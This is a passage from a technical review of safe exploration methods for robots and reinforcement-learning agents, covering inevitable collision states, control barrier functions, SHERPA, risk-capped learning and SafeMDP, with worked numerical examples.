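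A turn at constant speed v and turn rate ω follows a circle of radius v/ω, which here is 1.2/(π/4), or about 1.5 metres. After a quarter circle, the quadrotor is one radius closer to the wall and flying parallel to it. In a corner, however, turning away from one wall means turning towards the other. The quadrotor has to turn through 135 degrees before it stops approaching the second wall, and by then it is 2.6 metres closer (1 + 1/√2 radii). Braking works better there, because three metres along the diagonal bring the quadrotor only 2.1 metres closer to each wall. This fits the observations of Mannucci and colleagues, whose controller usually steered away from walls but sometimes reversed when heading for a corner.

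The controller acts in half-second steps, so it may read the warning up to half a second late. Steering then takes effect at once, but braking from level flight takes another step because the quadrotor must first tilt backwards. With these delays, the head-on turn is the only entry in the table that still fits within 2.5 metres. The quadrotor can also tilt back and then turn while it slows down. Without delays, this combination takes less room than either manoeuvre alone, but with them it needs about 2.8 metres in the corner. An agent that can only brake would have to stay below about 0.9 m/s.

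A further difficulty is that the controller predicted at most 2.5 seconds ahead. In the worst case, a quarter turn takes two seconds and stopping from full speed takes five, so the controller could predict a complete quarter turn but not a complete stop.

### States that no manoeuvre can save

An agent that can't avoid a collision by braking may still avoid it by turning. Its state is an inevitable collision state only if every manoeuvre would fail. Fraichard and Asama's definition, in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* (2003), covers both moving and stationary obstacles.

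The corner shows why an agent can't find these states by checking one obstacle at a time. If the quadrotor approaches a single wall at 45 degrees, it can turn away within about 0.45 metres. It can do this with either wall of the corner, but each turn takes it towards the other wall. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) defines a state as doomed if every manoeuvre from it hits at least one obstacle. Checking fewer manoeuvres can only enlarge the set of states that meet this condition, so an agent that checks just a few may reject safe states but never accepts a doomed one.

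A backward reachable set gives the same answer without a list of manoeuvres. As with the layers of unsafe states in the previous section, the designer starts from the fatal states and keeps adding states from which every action could lead into the set, until none are left. With a bounding model, an action counts as dangerous if any of its predicted next states lies in the set. The states outside the set form the largest safe set that the model can certify. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) applies this approach to robots among stationary obstacles, and so avoids the errors of testing only a sample of the possible commands.

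For continuous motion, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes a value for each state, equal to the smallest distance from any hazard that the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible. For an agent at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with braking as its only option, the value is

d − v²/(2a).

A negative value means a collision is inevitable. The car on the ice from the first section is 60 metres from the edge and moving at 20 m/s, so its value is 60 − 200 = −140 metres.

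### Treating unseen space as occupied

All these calculations require the positions of the hazards, and an explorer knows only those it has sensed. It can treat all unseen space as occupied. Before each action, it checks that the action would leave it a path to a complete stop entirely within space it has observed to be free. If no new action passes the check, it follows the stopping path it already has. The controller that Mitsch and colleagues verified works this way, choosing a new course when their distance condition holds and otherwise braking along its previous one.

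This rule keeps the agent safe indefinitely if the world is stationary, the sensor detects every hazard within its range, and the agent knows a lower limit on its braking and an upper limit on its delay. The proof is by induction. The agent starts at rest in free space, so it has a stopping path. Every action it accepts leaves it with another stopping path. If it accepts none, it follows the path it already has and comes to rest, where nothing can hit it because the world is stationary.

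Any positive sensing range is then enough, since a short range only forces the agent to move slowly. The agent also has a lot of freedom to explore, because it may choose at random among the actions that pass the check, and each step into observed free space brings new space into view.

The rule relies on the agent being safe at rest. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it needs room to circle repeatedly within observed free space. At 15 m/s and a turn rate of half a radian per second, the circle is 60 metres across, and with a shorter view the pilot can't apply the rule. A quadrotor can stop and hover, but it must keep enough charge to land.

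Moving hazards cause a more serious problem. Bouraine and colleagues consider a robot that knows only the maximum speed of the objects around it. An object could come out of the space the robot can't see at any moment, so the region it knows will be free shrinks from the edges at that speed. If the robot sees ten metres in every direction and objects move at up to 2 m/s, no part of that region is certain to be free after five seconds. No course of action, including standing still, is then provably safe forever.

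Bouraine and colleagues settle for passive safety, meaning the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". The robot avoids every state from which all its braking manoeuvres would end in a collision before it stops. Their navigation program, PassAvoid, tests a sample of possible commands at each step. A sample might contain no safe command, so the program always includes the next command of a braking manoeuvre it has already checked. They prove that a robot starting at rest therefore always has a safe command available, and they tested the program in simulation.

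A robot may have to move much more slowly near hidden areas than its sensor range alone would require. Suppose a robot is approaching a doorway five metres ahead and can't see through it. It brakes at 2 m/s², reacts within half a second and doesn't accelerate in the meantime. If everything behind the doorway is stationary, the formula by Mitsch and colleagues gives a speed limit of about 3.6 m/s. If a person might come out at 2 m/s, the limit falls to 2 m/s, which guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet.

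Passive safety isn't enough if being hit is fatal, since a robot that stops on a railway line is passively safe. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to stop. The robot adds V²/(2b_o) + τ_oV to its distance, where b_o is the weakest braking and τ_o the longest reaction time of the other vehicle. This prevents a collision only if the other vehicle brakes. Bouraine and colleagues show that if all moving objects follow passive safety, they never collide, because a collision requires at least one of them to be moving.

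Guarantees of permanent safety among moving obstacles need further assumptions. Bouraine and colleagues cite older results that assume either that the robot is several times faster than every obstacle or that obstacles always appear beyond a distance that depends on their number, size and speed. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* likewise reports that permanent safety is impossible in general but achieves it in two special cases. A viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can satisfy its constraints forever, so it corresponds to the largest safe set.

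### Control barrier functions

An agent that has a safe set still needs a quick way to decide which actions keep it there. A control barrier function provides one. Arslan and Atanasov (2026), in *Control Barrier Corridors*, define it as a smooth function h of the state x that is non-negative on safe states and negative elsewhere, and whose gradient ∇h isn't zero at the boundary. If the control u makes the state change at the rate f(x, u), then at every safe state some available control must satisfy

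∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Well inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but the limit becomes tighter as h approaches zero. At the boundary h may not fall at all, so the state can't leave the safe set.

Distance alone doesn't work as a barrier function for a vehicle with momentum. If the vehicle reaches the wall at speed v, the distance is falling at the rate v, and no braking force can change that instantly. The reachability value h = d − v²/(2a) avoids this problem. If u is the vehicle's acceleration towards the wall, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Under full braking, u = −a and this rate is zero, so the vehicle always has a control that satisfies the barrier condition. For the quadrotor at 1 m/s, 2.5 metres from a wall and with a = 0.24 m/s², h is about 0.42. With α(h) = h, the condition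 requires it to slow down by at least 0.14 m/s². If it didn't slow down until h reached zero, it would have to brake at the full 0.24 m/s².

In reinforcement learning, a barrier function can serve as a shield. The learner proposes a control, and the shield executes the closest control that satisfies the inequality. For many vehicles, the control enters the dynamics linearly, so the inequality is linear in u and a computer can find the closest permitted control very quickly. With this shield, the learner can follow any exploration rule, as long as the agent knows its state accurately enough to evaluate h.

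### Barrier functions from live sensor maps

In an unknown environment, the agent has to build h while it moves. *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this from a map that divides the surroundings into free and occupied cells. It treats h as a temperature, fixed at −1 on the edges of obstacles and at +1 at a chosen safety distance from them. Each cell in between takes the average of its four neighbours, a discrete version of the equation for steady heat flow. The result is one smooth function for any number of obstacles of any shape.

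In simulation, the program took an average of 9.31 milliseconds to build the function on a map of 200 by 200 cells, each one centimetre wide. The robot reached three targets in turn among eight obstacles, and h stayed above zero throughout. In a physical test, two small wheeled robots crossed a three-metre arena with four fixed panels, each treating the other as a moving obstacle. Building the function took about 13 milliseconds per robot, in which time a robot at its top speed of 0.15 m/s travels about two millimetres. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions for the maps, and a separate computer ran the calculations.

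The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers less than these tests do. It assumes that the robot knows its state exactly and can set its velocity directly, so that it has no braking distance. The assumption about velocity is nearly true at 0.15 m/s but not for a fast vehicle. The inequality also has no term for changes in h when an obstacle moves, so the proof does not cover the test with two robots, though that test is still evidence about moving obstacles. The method also gives the edge of the map the safe temperature of +1, which treats unseen space as free. This does little harm to a slow robot at the centre of a map that reaches a metre in each direction, but a vehicle that needs more than a metre to stop could hit something beyond the edge.

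Arslan and Atanasov use barrier functions to choose places to go. Their control barrier corridor is the set of goals towards which the robot can start moving without violating the inequality. Suppose that the robot sets its velocity directly and approaches a goal x* at κ times its remaining distance, and that α(h) = αh for a constant α. The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (x* − x) ≥ −(α/κ)h(x).

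If h is convex, h(x*) is at least h(x) + ∇h(x) · (x* − x), and so at least (1 − α/κ)h(x). When α = κ, this lower bound is zero, so the goal x* is safe. When α is twice κ, the bound is −h(x), which does not guarantee that the goal is safe. A robot 2.5 metres from the safety margin around an obstacle could then accept a goal five metres ahead, on the far side of the obstacle.

The paper demonstrates the method on a mobile robot that follows a path while exploring an unknown environment, and discusses extensions to wheeled robots that can't move sideways. The corridor depends only on obstacles that have a barrier function. To follow the rule about unseen space, an explorer would also need barriers at the limits of its view.

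Neither proof accounts for a fast vehicle's braking distance. Reachability analysis does, but it takes too long to repeat for every new view. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation from October 2026, Derajić trains neural networks on reachability solutions in advance. During operation, a network computes a correction from the current observation, and the program subtracts it from the distance to the nearest obstacle to get a safety function. The correction can't be negative, so the program never classifies a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, however inaccurate the network is.

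This guarantee covers fatal states but not lead-to-fatal ones. For the quadrotor flying at 1.2 m/s towards a wall 2.5 metres away, with braking as its only option, the right correction is 3.0 metres, which gives a value of −0.5. If a network gave a correction of 2.0 metres, the value would be +0.5 and the lead-to-fatal state would be classified as safe. Derajić therefore calls the learned functions barrier candidates. In simulations and in physical tests with ground and aerial robots, his methods avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed barriers, especially with moving obstacles and short prediction horizons.

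Most of these networks learned from solutions on a grid, which limits them to simple vehicle models. Mannucci and colleagues divided each of the quadrotor's four continuous state variables into 20 intervals, which, combined with its three tilt settings, gave 480,000 cells. With 13 continuous state variables, the same resolution would require about 8 × 10¹⁶ cells. Derajić's last method replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands, such as full braking or the sharpest possible turn, because for many vehicles the best command is always an extreme one. It produces barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables.

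## Exploring with a warning signal and a way back

The stopping rule in the previous section doesn't work for an aeroplane, or for a turbine controller that doesn't know in advance which conditions are safe to hold. Before trying something new, such an agent needs another way to escape danger, usually a way back to conditions it has already survived.

### A safety function and a backup policy

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), worked out this idea for industrial plants. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold, and they sort states by what can still happen from them:

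- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows.
- A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

The supercritical states include the lead-to-fatal states and those from which the agent could still escape with luck. In a safe state, any action leaves the agent in a critical state at worst, and from there the right policy can still return it to a safe state. Safe exploration therefore requires that such a policy exists and that the agent starts in a safe state.

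The agent has a backup policy that leads it from critical states back to safe ones. A safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would ever receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is below the fatal threshold, the agent doesn't take the action.

An existing plant controller can serve as the backup policy. Otherwise the agent can learn one from recorded data with a modified value function:

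Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

This equation uses the lowest future reward instead of the sum of all future rewards, assuming the worst possible next state and the best possible actions afterwards.

Hans and colleagues tested the method on a simplified gas turbine. The agent can raise, keep or lower the fuel in steps of 0.05, and more fuel gives more power. Each step multiplies the humming in the combustion chamber by twice the new fuel level, so the humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below. Strong humming damages the turbine. If the fuel is at 0.8, the humming grows by a factor of 3.6 before it starts to fall, even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step. By the paper's equations, any humming above about 2 at this fuel level is therefore supercritical, although the reward at that point is still about 2.4, above the fatal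 threshold of −1.

The agent explored a large part of the state space without a fatal transition, both with a hand-written backup policy and with one learned from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. The learned policy was less safe, so the agent rejected actions it would have accepted with a better backup, and it explored a smaller area.

The safety function is the weak point because it is only an estimate, extrapolated from the rewards seen so far to dangers the agent has never met. That can work for humming, which builds up gradually, but the reward near a cliff may not indicate that the edge is close. Hans and colleagues list the safety function's error as an open question.

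### One decision with SHERPA

An agent in unknown surroundings rarely has a backup policy that works everywhere. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2015) instead had the agent find short backups as it explores. Their algorithm, *SHERPA* (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), needs a warning signal and a bounding model, but no safe policy known in advance.

A backup has to lead back to a state the agent has visited, and the whole path has to stay within the known safe space (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022, *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*). In practice, Mannucci and colleagues accept a backup that ends close to a visited state. If the search finds no backup for an action, the agent doesn't take that action.

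*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* (Feith, 2020) illustrates the search with three candidates. One leaves the known safe space, one ends too far from any visited state, and one passes. A simplified numerical example has the same three outcomes.

Suppose a drone is hovering at position 0 in a corridor and has visited no other state. Its sensor has a range of 1.2 metres and is giving no warning, so the corridor is free for 1.2 metres in both directions. The bounding model puts the drone's acceleration, forwards or backwards, between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s². A backup must end within 0.8 metres and 0.4 m/s of a visited state. The learner proposes accelerating forwards for one second.

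The program first predicts that this action will leave the drone between 0.12 and 0.30 metres along the corridor, moving at 0.24 to 0.6 m/s. From this whole range of states, it then predicts the result of each candidate backup.

| Candidate backup | Position at the end | Speed at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the speed for 2 s | 0.60 to 1.50 m | 0.24 to 0.60 m/s | Rejected: may leave the known safe space |
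| Brake and reverse for 2 s | −0.60 to 1.02 m | −0.96 to 0.12 m/s | Rejected: may end too far from the visited state |
| Brake for 1 s | 0.06 to 0.78 m | −0.36 to 0.36 m/s | Accepted |

Since one backup passes, the drone carries out the action. If its real acceleration is 0.4 m/s², it is now at 0.2 metres, moving at 0.4 m/s. The sensor gives no warning, which means the corridor is clear up to 1.4 metres. The learner proposes accelerating for another second. Even if the drone then braked immediately, it could reach 1.78 metres, so no backup passes and SHERPA rejects the action. The drone can still follow the braking plan from the previous decision.

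In the example, the range of possible positions also widens, from 0.18 metres after the first second to 0.72 metres after one second of braking and 1.62 metres after two. Most of this growth comes from the interval calculation, which lets the acceleration take a new value at every step, so the errors add up. If the drone has one fixed but unknown acceleration, the errors largely cancel, and its position after one second of accelerating and two of braking is uncertain by only 0.18 metres. A long backup may therefore fail the test even though it would work.

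### Why the agent should return to a visited state

The warning signal can't detect lead-to-fatal states, but a way back can rule them out. If the dynamics are deterministic and a backup returns the agent exactly to a visited state, the agent could repeat the same actions and backup forever. None of the states on this loop is fatal, so together they form a safe set, and none of them can be lead-to-fatal.

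Returning close to a visited state doesn't prove as much. In the example, the drone may still be moving forwards at 0.36 m/s when its backup ends, although it was at rest in the visited state. The drone happens to have enough room to stop, but neither of SHERPA's conditions checks this. On the icy plateau, a slightly higher speed could carry the car over the edge.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter condition that requires each plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. The agent then always has a safe action, because it can at least finish its last plan. But the designer has to know the region and the controller beforehand, a requirement SHERPA was meant to avoid.

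Under a rule of this kind, the learner may choose among permitted actions at random, by curiosity or by expected reward. But the rule excludes harmless moves that can't be undone, such as dropping down a step too high to climb. Read strictly, it would even stop a drone from flying, because the battery can't regain charge in the air. So the designer has to decide which differences between two states matter.

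De Buysscher and colleagues consider the need for a bounding model a serious drawback of SHERPA. Their own design estimates the model while the agent learns, but they restrict it to linear systems whose motions don't influence each other.

### Ranking commands by a safety metric

In 2016, Mannucci and colleagues replaced the search for backups with a method that needs less computation. They divided the state space into tiles. For every tile and action, they used the bounding model to find all the tiles the system could reach in one step, and stored the results as a graph.

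The tiles also add uncertainty. In the quadrotor task, a tile is half a metre wide and a step lasts half a second. A quadrotor flying along the room at 0.6 m/s covers 0.3 metres per step, which may or may not take it into the next tile, so the graph includes both possibilities. After five steps the quadrotor has flown 1.5 metres, but in the graph it may have moved between zero and five tiles, or up to 2.5 metres.

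At each step, the controller considers commands that repeat one action three, four or five times. The quadrotor has five actions, so there are 15 candidate commands. For each one, the controller uses the graph to find the collection of tiles where the system might end up, and rates that collection with a safety metric. It then carries out the first action of the best command, reads the new state and the warning signal, and starts again.

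The operative metric uses what the warning signal has revealed. All tiles start as unknown (−100). When the signal is silent, the controller marks tiles that lie entirely within range as safe (0) and its current tile as explored (1). When the signal sounds, it marks every unknown tile that is even partly within range as possibly fatal (−1,000,000). A command's rating is the average over its collection. One possibly fatal tile among 1,000 safe ones lowers the average to about −1,000, so a command that leads to completely unknown territory rates higher. The metric approximates the fatal function, however, so a tile marked safe may still be lead-to-fatal.

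The proximity metric rates a collection C by how close it is to tiles the system has visited:

prox(C) = −d(c, nearest visited tile) − η · d(c, farthest tile in C).

Here c is the centre of the collection, d is a weighted distance counted in tiles, and η is a constant below 1, so widely scattered predictions score lower. The designer gives more weight to quantities the controller can't change quickly. For the quadrotor, position has a weight of 5, speed 2, and heading and tilt 1 each. One metre from a visited position counts for 10, and a quarter turn from a visited heading counts for 5. This metric ignores the warning signal, so the controller has to check separately for possibly fatal tiles.

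A later algorithm, OptiSHERPA, uses safety metrics to handle systems whose dynamics are too complex for SHERPA alone. Mannucci and colleagues presented it in 2018 and applied it to altitude control of a simulated aircraft.

### What happened to the quadrotor

A run of the quadrotor task succeeded if it lasted 300 steps, or 150 seconds, without hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limit. A controller that chose actions at random lasted 19.3 steps on average. With the operative metric, the controller completed every run and covered the room well.

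With the proximity metric, it completed 44% of its runs and lasted 161 steps on average. Its behaviour depended on the first few seconds. If it happened to start with a steady turn, it kept turning for the rest of the run. Otherwise it slowed down and drifted towards a wall. If it was still moving too fast when it got there, it crashed. If not, it reversed and kept drifting back and forth using the same manoeuvre.

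The formula explains why exploration stopped. The first term is at most zero, and it reaches zero only for visited tiles. Once the quadrotor has flown a full circle, another lap keeps it among visited tiles, and leaving the circle lowers the score unless the prediction also becomes narrower. At the simulation's speeds and turn rates, the circle was about 0.8 to 1.5 metres across in a room ten metres wide, and a lap took six to eight seconds. The quadrotor could therefore fly the same circle about 20 times and learn almost nothing about the room.

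This is safe in the sense that a closed loop of survived states is a safe set. To learn, the agent needs a separate incentive to leave the loop, and Mannucci and colleagues suggest combining the metric with something that promotes exploration.

### Why the aircraft failed

The aircraft had to stay within its altitude limits and keep its angle of attack between −15 and 12 degrees for 600 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The controller completed 15.7% of its runs with the operative metric, as reported in the first section, and 22% with the proximity metric. The average run lasted 154 steps with the operative metric, 350 with the proximity metric and 60 with random actions.

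The main difficulty was that the elevator changes altitude too slowly for half-second predictions to show much effect. By the paper's equations, holding the strongest upward command for half a second instead of the strongest downward one changes the altitude by less than a foot, while one tile was 6.4 feet high. The predicted altitudes were therefore nearly the same for every command, so the operative metric did not favor pulling up during a gentle descent.

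The tiles were also too coarse to show whether the aircraft was descending. A tile spanned 3.6 degrees of pitch and about 1.1 degrees of angle of attack. Two aircraft in the same tile could therefore differ by up to 4.7 degrees in flight path angle, the angle between the direction of flight and the horizontal. At 300 feet per second, their rates of climb could differ by about 24 feet per second.

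The limited foresight matters because altitudes close to the limit can be lead-to-fatal. Levelling out from a three-degree descent takes more than a second and at least 13 feet, even with the strongest permitted command, so an aircraft in such a descent ten feet above the lower limit can't be saved. The warning signal had a range of 30 feet, so before it gave any warning the controller had already marked most of those last feet as safe.

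As the aircraft approached the limit, the five-step commands looked unsafe first, so the controller discarded them and was left with commands of three or four steps. This meant it looked even less far ahead. When no command looked safe, it picked an action at random and soon failed. The paper doesn't establish whether the aircraft could still have been saved at that point. A controller that only ranks commands keeps no backup, whereas an agent using SHERPA would still have had the one from its previous decision.

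The proximity metric did better because it discouraged changes in altitude, but it also made the controller repeat what it had already experienced. In one run, the aircraft began to descend, and the controller kept it descending at a nearly constant rate until it reached the limit after about 27 seconds. In a successful run, the controller kept the aircraft within one degree of level flight and explored very little.

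### Capping an estimated risk

A bounding model has to allow for every possible outcome, however unlikely. The agent can explore more freely if it instead estimates probabilities and accepts a small risk. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method.

Their agent perceives more than a warning signal would provide. It can see every state it could reach within O steps and knows which of them are unsafe, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. For each state and action, it keeps a count for every possible outcome. The designer chooses the starting counts, which serve as the agent's prior. If an action has five possible outcomes and each starts with a count of 1, the agent at first gives each a probability of 20%. Every observed outcome then adds 1 to its count.

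The agent uses these estimates to calculate the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, where m is at most O. It works backwards from the unsafe states it can see and assumes that after its current action it will behave as safely as it knows how. Mitta and colleagues compare this to someone learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it slightly, lands, and tries a little more each time.

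The agent also takes into account how uncertain its estimate is. If the estimated risk has mean r and variance V, the agent can be confident to level C that the risk is below

Φ = r + √(V · C / (1 − C)).

With an estimated risk of 5%, a standard deviation of 3% and a required confidence of 90%, Φ is 14%. The agent may take only actions whose Φ is below a cap, Φ_max. The required confidence falls as the agent returns to the same state, so the agent gradually takes actions it is less sure about. If no action meets the cap, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

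Mitta and colleagues tested the method in a simulation called BridgeCross, a slippery grid of 20 by 20 cells in which the agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It moves as intended 96% of the time and can see two steps ahead. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe cell or has taken 400 steps. The three priors differ in the starting count of the intended outcome, which is 1, 12 or 96, against 1 for each of the others. The last prior matches the true probabilities. These are averages over ten agents, each with five actions:

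| Method | Cap | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior count 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Prior count 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Prior count 12 | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Prior count 12 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Prior count 96 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Prior count 96 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

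All the capped agents failed less often than the Q-learning agent, and most also learned faster, because they survived long enough to find the bridge. But for agents that started without any information, the stricter cap raised the failure rate from 11% to 28% of episodes.

The rule for cases where no action meets the cap explains this. At first, such an agent estimates that every action near an unsafe cell has more than a 1% risk, so it picks one at random. Suppose it estimates a one-in-five chance that each action leads into the unsafe cell. After one harmless try, its estimate for that action falls to one in six. That action now looks safest, so the agent keeps choosing it and never tests the others. The cap didn't limit the actual risk to one agent, which kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped.

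The accurate prior also led to more failures than the rougher one at the same cap, 14.4 against 0.5. An agent with the accurate prior correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell, so it would walk right beside one. An agent with the rougher prior estimated the chance at 6.25% and kept its distance. This overestimate acted as a safety margin, but it was a drawback when there was more to learn. With nine actions instead of five, the agents with the rougher prior crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes under the 1% cap, compared with 444.7 times under the 33% cap.

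In a second test, the agent played a version of the video game Pacman in which a ghost moved towards it 90% of the time. The agent could see three steps ahead. It failed 77 times in 311 episodes when it calculated risk over two steps, and 68 times in 275 episodes when it calculated risk over three. Mitta and colleagues ended each test as soon as the success rate passed 75%, so both agents failed in about a quarter of their episodes, and they ran only one agent of each kind. The results therefore don't show that looking further ahead made the agent safer per episode. Ordinary Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes.

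Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but only if the agent tries every reachable state and action infinitely often, which a cautious agent avoids doing. The cap applies to each decision separately, so the risks can compound over a run. A danger more than m steps away isn't counted, even if the agent can no longer avoid it.

### What a strict guarantee would require

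To be certain of never entering a fatal state with a warning signal and a way back, an agent would need all of the following:

- The warning signal never misses a danger within its range. All the simulations grant this.
- The model covers everything that can really happen. The 2016 simulations satisfy this by drawing the true parameters from the model's intervals. Mitta and colleagues use estimated probabilities, which can be wrong.
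- The agent checks the whole predicted path. The 2016 controller rates only where each command ends.
- The path ends in a safe set. In the 2016 simulations it only has to end in tiles that look safe or lie close to visited ones, and in those of Mitta and colleagues it only has to avoid unsafe states for m steps with high enough probability.
- The prediction is long enough to include a complete recovery. This fails clearly for the aircraft.
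- When no new action passes, the agent follows a backup that it has already checked. The 2016 controller acts at random instead, and the agent of Mitta and colleagues takes the action that looks least risky.

Under these conditions, the agent is safe by the same induction as the vehicle that always keeps a stopping path, provided that it starts with a valid backup and the dangers don't change in ways its model leaves out. It can then explore only as far as its backups reach. Mitta and colleagues accept this limit for safe learning in general, since an agent that avoids whatever it believes is too dangerous may never explore the entire state space.

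## Inferring safety from nearby states and trusted policies

A warning signal gives the agent information about states it hasn't reached yet. Some agents have no such sensor and can measure only how safe their current state is, for example by measuring the depth of the water around them. They can still judge a neighbouring state before entering it if they know that safety changes gradually. They can also start from a policy already known to be safe and return to it whenever they don't know enough to continue safely on their own.

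### How one measurement covers nearby states

Let r(s) be a number that measures how safe state s is, and let h be the threshold below which a state is fatal. The function r is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

for every pair of states, where d is the distance between them. If the agent measures a margin of m, so that r(s) = h + m, then every state within a distance of m/L is safe, because r can't fall by more than m over that distance.

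Suppose a robot wades into a lake and fails if the water is more than 0.5 metres deep. Its designer assumes that the bottom drops by at most 0.1 metres per metre travelled. From the shore, the robot can therefore infer that the first five metres are safe. The bottom actually drops by 0.05 metres per metre, so the water at the five-metre mark is 0.25 metres deep, and the robot can infer that another 2.5 metres are safe. After moving there and measuring again, it can add only 1.25 metres. Each move halves the remaining distance to the ten-metre mark, where the water becomes too deep, so the robot never crosses it.

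An overestimate of L only slows the robot down. With L = 0.2, each measurement covers a quarter of the remaining distance instead of half. An underestimate can be fatal on the first move, since L = 0.04 would certify the first 12.5 metres from the shore as safe. Measurement errors also shrink the area the robot can explore. If the depth reading can be off by 0.05 metres, the robot has to subtract that from its margin and can't get past the nine-metre mark, although the next metre is safe.

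The method fails when the bottom drops suddenly. If it drops by two metres at the six-metre mark, the robot still measures 0.25 metres at the five-metre mark, certifies the next 2.5 metres and drives over the edge. Its measurements up to the edge would be the same without the drop. Choosing a larger L doesn't help much. If the drop happens within ten centimetres, L has to be about 20. Even with the full margin of 0.5 metres, the robot can then certify only 2.5 centimetres, so it could never leave the shore if it moves ten centimetres at a time.

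The agent therefore needs a quantity that gets worse gradually before it reaches a fatal level, as depth, slope and temperature often do. The fatal function F is unsuitable because it jumps from 0 to 1. An agent that extends a mentor's advice to nearby states also needs a quantity that changes gradually.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an exploration algorithm called SafeMDP. Transitions are deterministic, and the agent knows them. It doesn't know r, but it can take a noisy measurement of r in the state it occupies.

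The algorithm models r as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the values of r at two states are correlated, and closer states typically have a stronger correlation. After each measurement, the model gives every state a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the measured states. The confidence interval for r(s) is μ(s) ± √β · σ(s), where a larger β means more caution. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower end l(s) never falls and the upper end u(s) never rises.

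Each round has five steps:

1. **Safety.** A state s passes if some accepted state s′ satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. This is the lake robot's rule, with the lower bound in place of an exact measurement.
2. **Reach.** The agent must be able to get to s in one step from an accepted state.
3. **Return.** From s, the agent must be able to get back to the accepted states, in any number of steps, through states that pass the safety test.
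4. **Choice.** Among the states that pass all three tests, the algorithm looks for those where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state. It picks the one with the widest confidence interval.
5. **Measurement.** The agent takes the shortest safe path there, measures r and updates the model.

The algorithm stops when no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

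Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state where r is below h. After finitely many measurements, it has also accepted every state that any algorithm could safely reach and certify while knowing r only to within ε. The theorem requires a correct L, a known limit B on how irregular r is relative to the kernel, and bounded measurement noise with zero mean. The agent must also start in a set of safe states where it can travel from any state to any other. This set can be a single state with an action that leads back to itself.

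All the certificates rely on the same confidence intervals, so the risk doesn't compound as the agent moves. But this makes the intervals very wide. The theorem sets

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t counts the measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements could give about r. For the rover experiment below, with δ = 0.01, this puts the ends of the interval hundreds of standard deviations from the mean, even at the first measurement.

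### A rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an elevation map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a cautious limit of 25 degrees. The rover was always allowed to go downhill, so it could enter a crater in one corner of the map but couldn't get out.

They fixed β at 2, so the interval extends only 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. They also certified moves directly from these intervals, without the Lipschitz rule. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment. By the model's estimate, a move that barely passes has about an 8% chance of exceeding the 25-degree limit.

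The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe climb. A version that didn't look for measurements likely to certify new states was also safe, but it explored only a small part of the area. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and a rover that moved at random eventually attempted an unsafe climb. The experiment used one map, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage. Tuning by trial and error on unknown ground would risk crashing the rover.

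SafeMDP can average out random errors in its measurements but not systematic ones. If the rover's height readings are all one metre too high, its slope estimates are unaffected, because slope depends only on differences in height. But if the readings understate every height difference by 20%, a 30-degree slope is measured as just under 25 degrees, which uses up the whole safety margin. Further measurements would only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong value.

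### Safe places the agent never visits

SafeMDP fully explores only the region it can reach safely. If a band of fatally steep ground separates two safe plains, the rover can't explore the second plain, because it moves one square at a time and would have to cross the band to get there.

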